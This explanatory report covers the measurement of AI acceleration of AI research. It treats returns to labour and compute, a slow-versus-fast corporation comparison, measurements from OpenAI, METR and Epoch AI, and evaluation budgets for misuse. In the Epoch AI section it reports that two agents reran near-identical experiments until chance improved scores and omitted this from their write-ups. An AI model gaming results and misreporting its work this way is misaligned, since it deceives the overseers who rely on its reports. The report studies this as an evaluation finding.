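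| Copies | Output if *p* = 0.3 | Output if *p* = 0.5 | Output if *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 100 | 631 |

With *p* = 0.5, 10,000 copies produce only 100 times the output of one. A single copy running 100 times as fast would match them.

The formula overvalues large numbers of weak researchers. With *p* = 0.5, four copies of a model always match one copy of a model twice as good. But a model that can't recognise a promising idea may not find one, however many copies work on the problem.

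New ideas also need testing. AI researchers try out their methods by training models, which takes chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a standard economic formula, called Cobb–Douglas, in which research labour and experiment compute matter about equally:

progress in methods = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, 100 times as much labour gives ten times as much progress. With *p* = 0.5, 10,000 copies would therefore speed up progress in methods only tenfold.

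Running the copies also takes chips. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that many automated researchers could work in parallel only as long as compute is available. If a company spends a share *x* of its chips on running AI researchers and the rest on experiments, progress is proportional to

*x*^(*p*/2) × (1 − *x*)^(1/2)

This is highest when *x* = *p* / (1 + *p*), which is a third of the chips for *p* = 0.5 and 23% for *p* = 0.3. Beyond that point, adding researchers slows progress, because they take too many chips away from experiments.

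Experiments could limit progress more than this. Under Cobb–Douglas, more labour can always make up, at least partly, for a shortage of compute. If every idea needed an experiment of a fixed size, extra labour would bring no further progress once all the chips were busy. Better decisions would still help, because researchers who choose their experiments well need fewer of them. Faster thinking would help less, because a training run takes the same time however quickly it was designed.

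OpenAI's experience suggests that its researchers have more experiments to run than their chips can handle. When the company restricted work on Astra in August, chip use by Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), growth in the use of other models offset about 85% of that drop.

### Slow and fast corporations

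In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approach the same question by imagining three companies that each have a total of 10 million years of computing on an H100, a common AI chip. The companies differ in how many staff they have, how good those staff are, and how long they have to use the computing.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
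| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Employees | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of researchers | None better than today's median | Today's mixture | All as good as the world's best |

AutomatedCorp represents a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person. This speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp brings a similar increase in speed and a larger increase in staff, so he expects at least a tenfold gain, and his best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far less productive than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp only slightly more productive, needs to explain why the returns to labour fall off just above today's level.

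They allow for the falling value of extra staff by assuming that *p* is 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Both steps then multiply the value of numbers by a little more than three. Putting the second step into the Cobb–Douglas formula shows where a 20-fold gain could come from:

| Change from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp | Increase in research labour | Increase in progress |
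|---|---|---|
| 50 times the speed | 50 | 7.1 |
| 50 times the staff | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Better researchers | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| All three | 400 | 20 |

The 2.5 for better researchers is just the figure needed to reach Greenblatt's guess. The other figures follow from his assumptions, under which speed contributes far more than the number of researchers. If he is right, an evaluator who counts how many AI researchers a company could run, but doesn't measure how fast they work, would miss most of the acceleration.

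There are reasons to doubt that the two steps are equivalent. Researchers have adapted their methods to today's mix of people and chips, so part of SlowCorp's difficulty would come from using methods designed for much more labour. AutomatedCorp would get no corresponding benefit. Greenblatt and Lifland also acknowledge that a few excellent researchers may matter more than a company full of them.

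They are sceptical that compute would hold AutomatedCorp back much. Computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and progress has continued. But researchers now need much larger experiments to learn anything about the best models. If the real limit is the number of experiments near that size, the growth in total computing is weak evidence about it.

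The comparison tests whether someone's guesses are consistent with each other. Checking whether the guesses are right requires measurements from real companies.

### Three measurements of AI's part in research

Three organisations published such measurements in the autumn of 2026, and their results seem at first to disagree. OpenAI reported that its research staff used 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of their own. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a new training method, and reports that the answer was "not yet".

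| Measurement | Result | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI | 3.1 | More copies, or copies that run for longer |
| Pace of benchmark progress at Anthropic, from METR | 1.9 times the earlier pace | Better decisions, more speed, more copies, or causes unrelated to AI |
| Share of a human method's gain, from Owen and Bye | 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, no improvement for Claude Fable 5 | Better decisions with a fixed amount of experiment compute |

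OpenAI's figure roughly measures throughput. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it counts hours of running time, so 3.1 workdays means 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day. An agent that took twice as long to do the same job would raise the figure. If agents were as good and as fast as people, going from 1 worker to 4.1 would double output with *p* = 0.5. But agents are faster than people at some work and much worse at other work, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

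OpenAI's other data suggest that agents mostly add speed and throughput, while people still make the important decisions. High-level planning makes up a very small share of the tokens agents write. Over the past six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly.

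### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's figure is much more relevant to capability thresholds for AI research, because it measures the pace of progress itself. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

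The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9-fold acceleration is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

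METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR writes that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The index also covers only tasks with checkable answers, the kind on which models have improved most.

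Even with these uncertainties, the estimate implies a much larger effect on researchers than a factor of two. Cotra's argument begins with the fact that AI capabilities grow from both larger training runs and better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to speed up by more than the total. Suppose each normally contributes half of the growth, and progress overall is now *k* times as fast. Then

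pace of improvement in methods = 2*k* − 1

Because labour and experiment compute matter equally in her model, the necessary increase in labour is the square of that. METR's range of estimates gives very different answers:

| Overall pace | Pace of improvement in methods | Increase in effective labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace would take an increase of 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees put their own speed-up at 12 times, which she finds surprisingly close. This agreement is weak support, because METR gave the polls little weight and her estimate depends on several rough assumptions. No experiment has measured the speed-up directly. The closest is METR's pilot, which covered only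 one task and found that people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6.

A tenfold increase in effective labour also has a much larger effect than ten times as many researchers would. Cotra compares it to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. With *p* = 0.5, a company would need 100 times as many people to get the same effect, and with *p* = 0.3 more than 2,000 times as many. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

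Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

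Chan and colleagues warn that faster progress could leave institutions even less prepared, since they already take years to understand and respond to a new technology. Automated researchers also produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to review in the same time, so a faster company needs more oversight while its staff have less time to provide it.

### Epoch AI's test of invention

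In Epoch AI's test, models work without human help. Epoch AI chose a recent technique called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and gave the problem SDPO addresses to two models that had never seen the paper. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of 125 chips for a day, and no internet access. Each had to come up with a better training method, build it, run experiments and decide when to stop.

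GPT-5.6 Sol's method at first appeared to reach 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after training for similar lengths of time, and left out gains from outside the task's rules, only 15% remained. Sol seems to have got even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents also tried to make up for a lack of good ideas by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their write-ups hardly mentioned these reruns, though their working notes show that they knew the reruns would inflate the results. The extra compute made their reports look better without improving their methods, which is the danger of giving many attempts to an agent that also chooses how to report them.

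Newer models did better, but neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 fully reproduced the SDPO paper's result, even though both had probably seen the paper in training. Owen and Bye infer that models still have difficulty both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. They tested only one invention, though, and a method that took people a long time to find may be an unusually hard test.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar outcome. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Outside AI research, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on the organisation's own tasks.

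These failures are compatible with a doubling of the pace at Anthropic, because people there still choose most of the directions and agents can save them a lot of time on everything else. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Together, these findings suggest that AI has accelerated research so far mainly through speed and throughput, and that people are still needed because its judgement is weak.

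Another possibility is that companies' internal models are better at research than those Epoch AI could test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the data from public models alone could be read as a single jump around the release of Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

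### Attackers' budgets and maximum budgets

Evaluators have to choose between testing a model on the budget its likely misusers have and testing it on the largest budget the evaluators can afford. Testing on the likely budget can miss dangerous uses that will soon become affordable as tokens get cheaper, while testing on the largest budget can lead a company to restrict a model over attacks that nobody would pay for.

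For biological weapons, the size of the token budget may matter less than it seems. A novice who needs advice can't gain laboratory skill from a larger budget, and models' scores on difficult health questions stopped improving at fairly small budgets. But health questions are only a rough guide to weapons work, and an expert developing something new might gain much more from long runs.

The budget matters more for cyberattacks because criminals can weigh the cost against the gain. If an attempt costs $100 and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $2,000 on average. A criminal would lose money attacking targets worth $500 but profit from those worth $100,000. An evaluator can therefore estimate a criminal's budget from the value of likely targets, but a government that wants secrets may pay far more than this calculation would justify.

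For AI research, the likely budget is nearly the same as the highest one, because the developer is the organisation most likely to use the model this way. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computation a day for agents, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. Mowshowitz quotes a forecaster's rough remark that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. A test that costs a few thousand dollars uses far less compute than a company could, so a poor result is weak evidence about what the company could achieve with thousands of agents.

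Falling prices erase the difference between the two kinds of test over time. If a successful run costs *R* times as much as an attacker can spend, and the price of the same performance falls by a factor of *g* each year, the attacker can afford it after

ln *R* / ln *g* years

Suppose completing an attack with a model costs $10,000 and a criminal has $100. The criminal has to wait two years if prices fall tenfold a year, or a little over four years if they fall threefold. Testing at ten times a criminal's likely budget therefore gives one year's warning at the faster rate and about two at the slower one.

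Cheaper tokens matter most where throughput limits the harm. They let a hacker run more attempts against more targets, but they don't make laboratory work cheaper. They help AI researchers less than the fall in price suggests because extra copies add little, unless the chips that make tokens cheaper also make experiments cheaper.

Attackers may also have to wait for a model they can run without its developer's safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are the obvious source. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best of them scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. A dangerous result from a closed model today therefore suggests that open models will reach the same level in about half a year.

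A company that runs a model on its own servers can test it at a likely budget, leave a margin, test again as prices fall, and tighten safeguards if the results get worse. Developers who plan to publish the weights have a much stronger reason to test at the highest budget they can afford, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.
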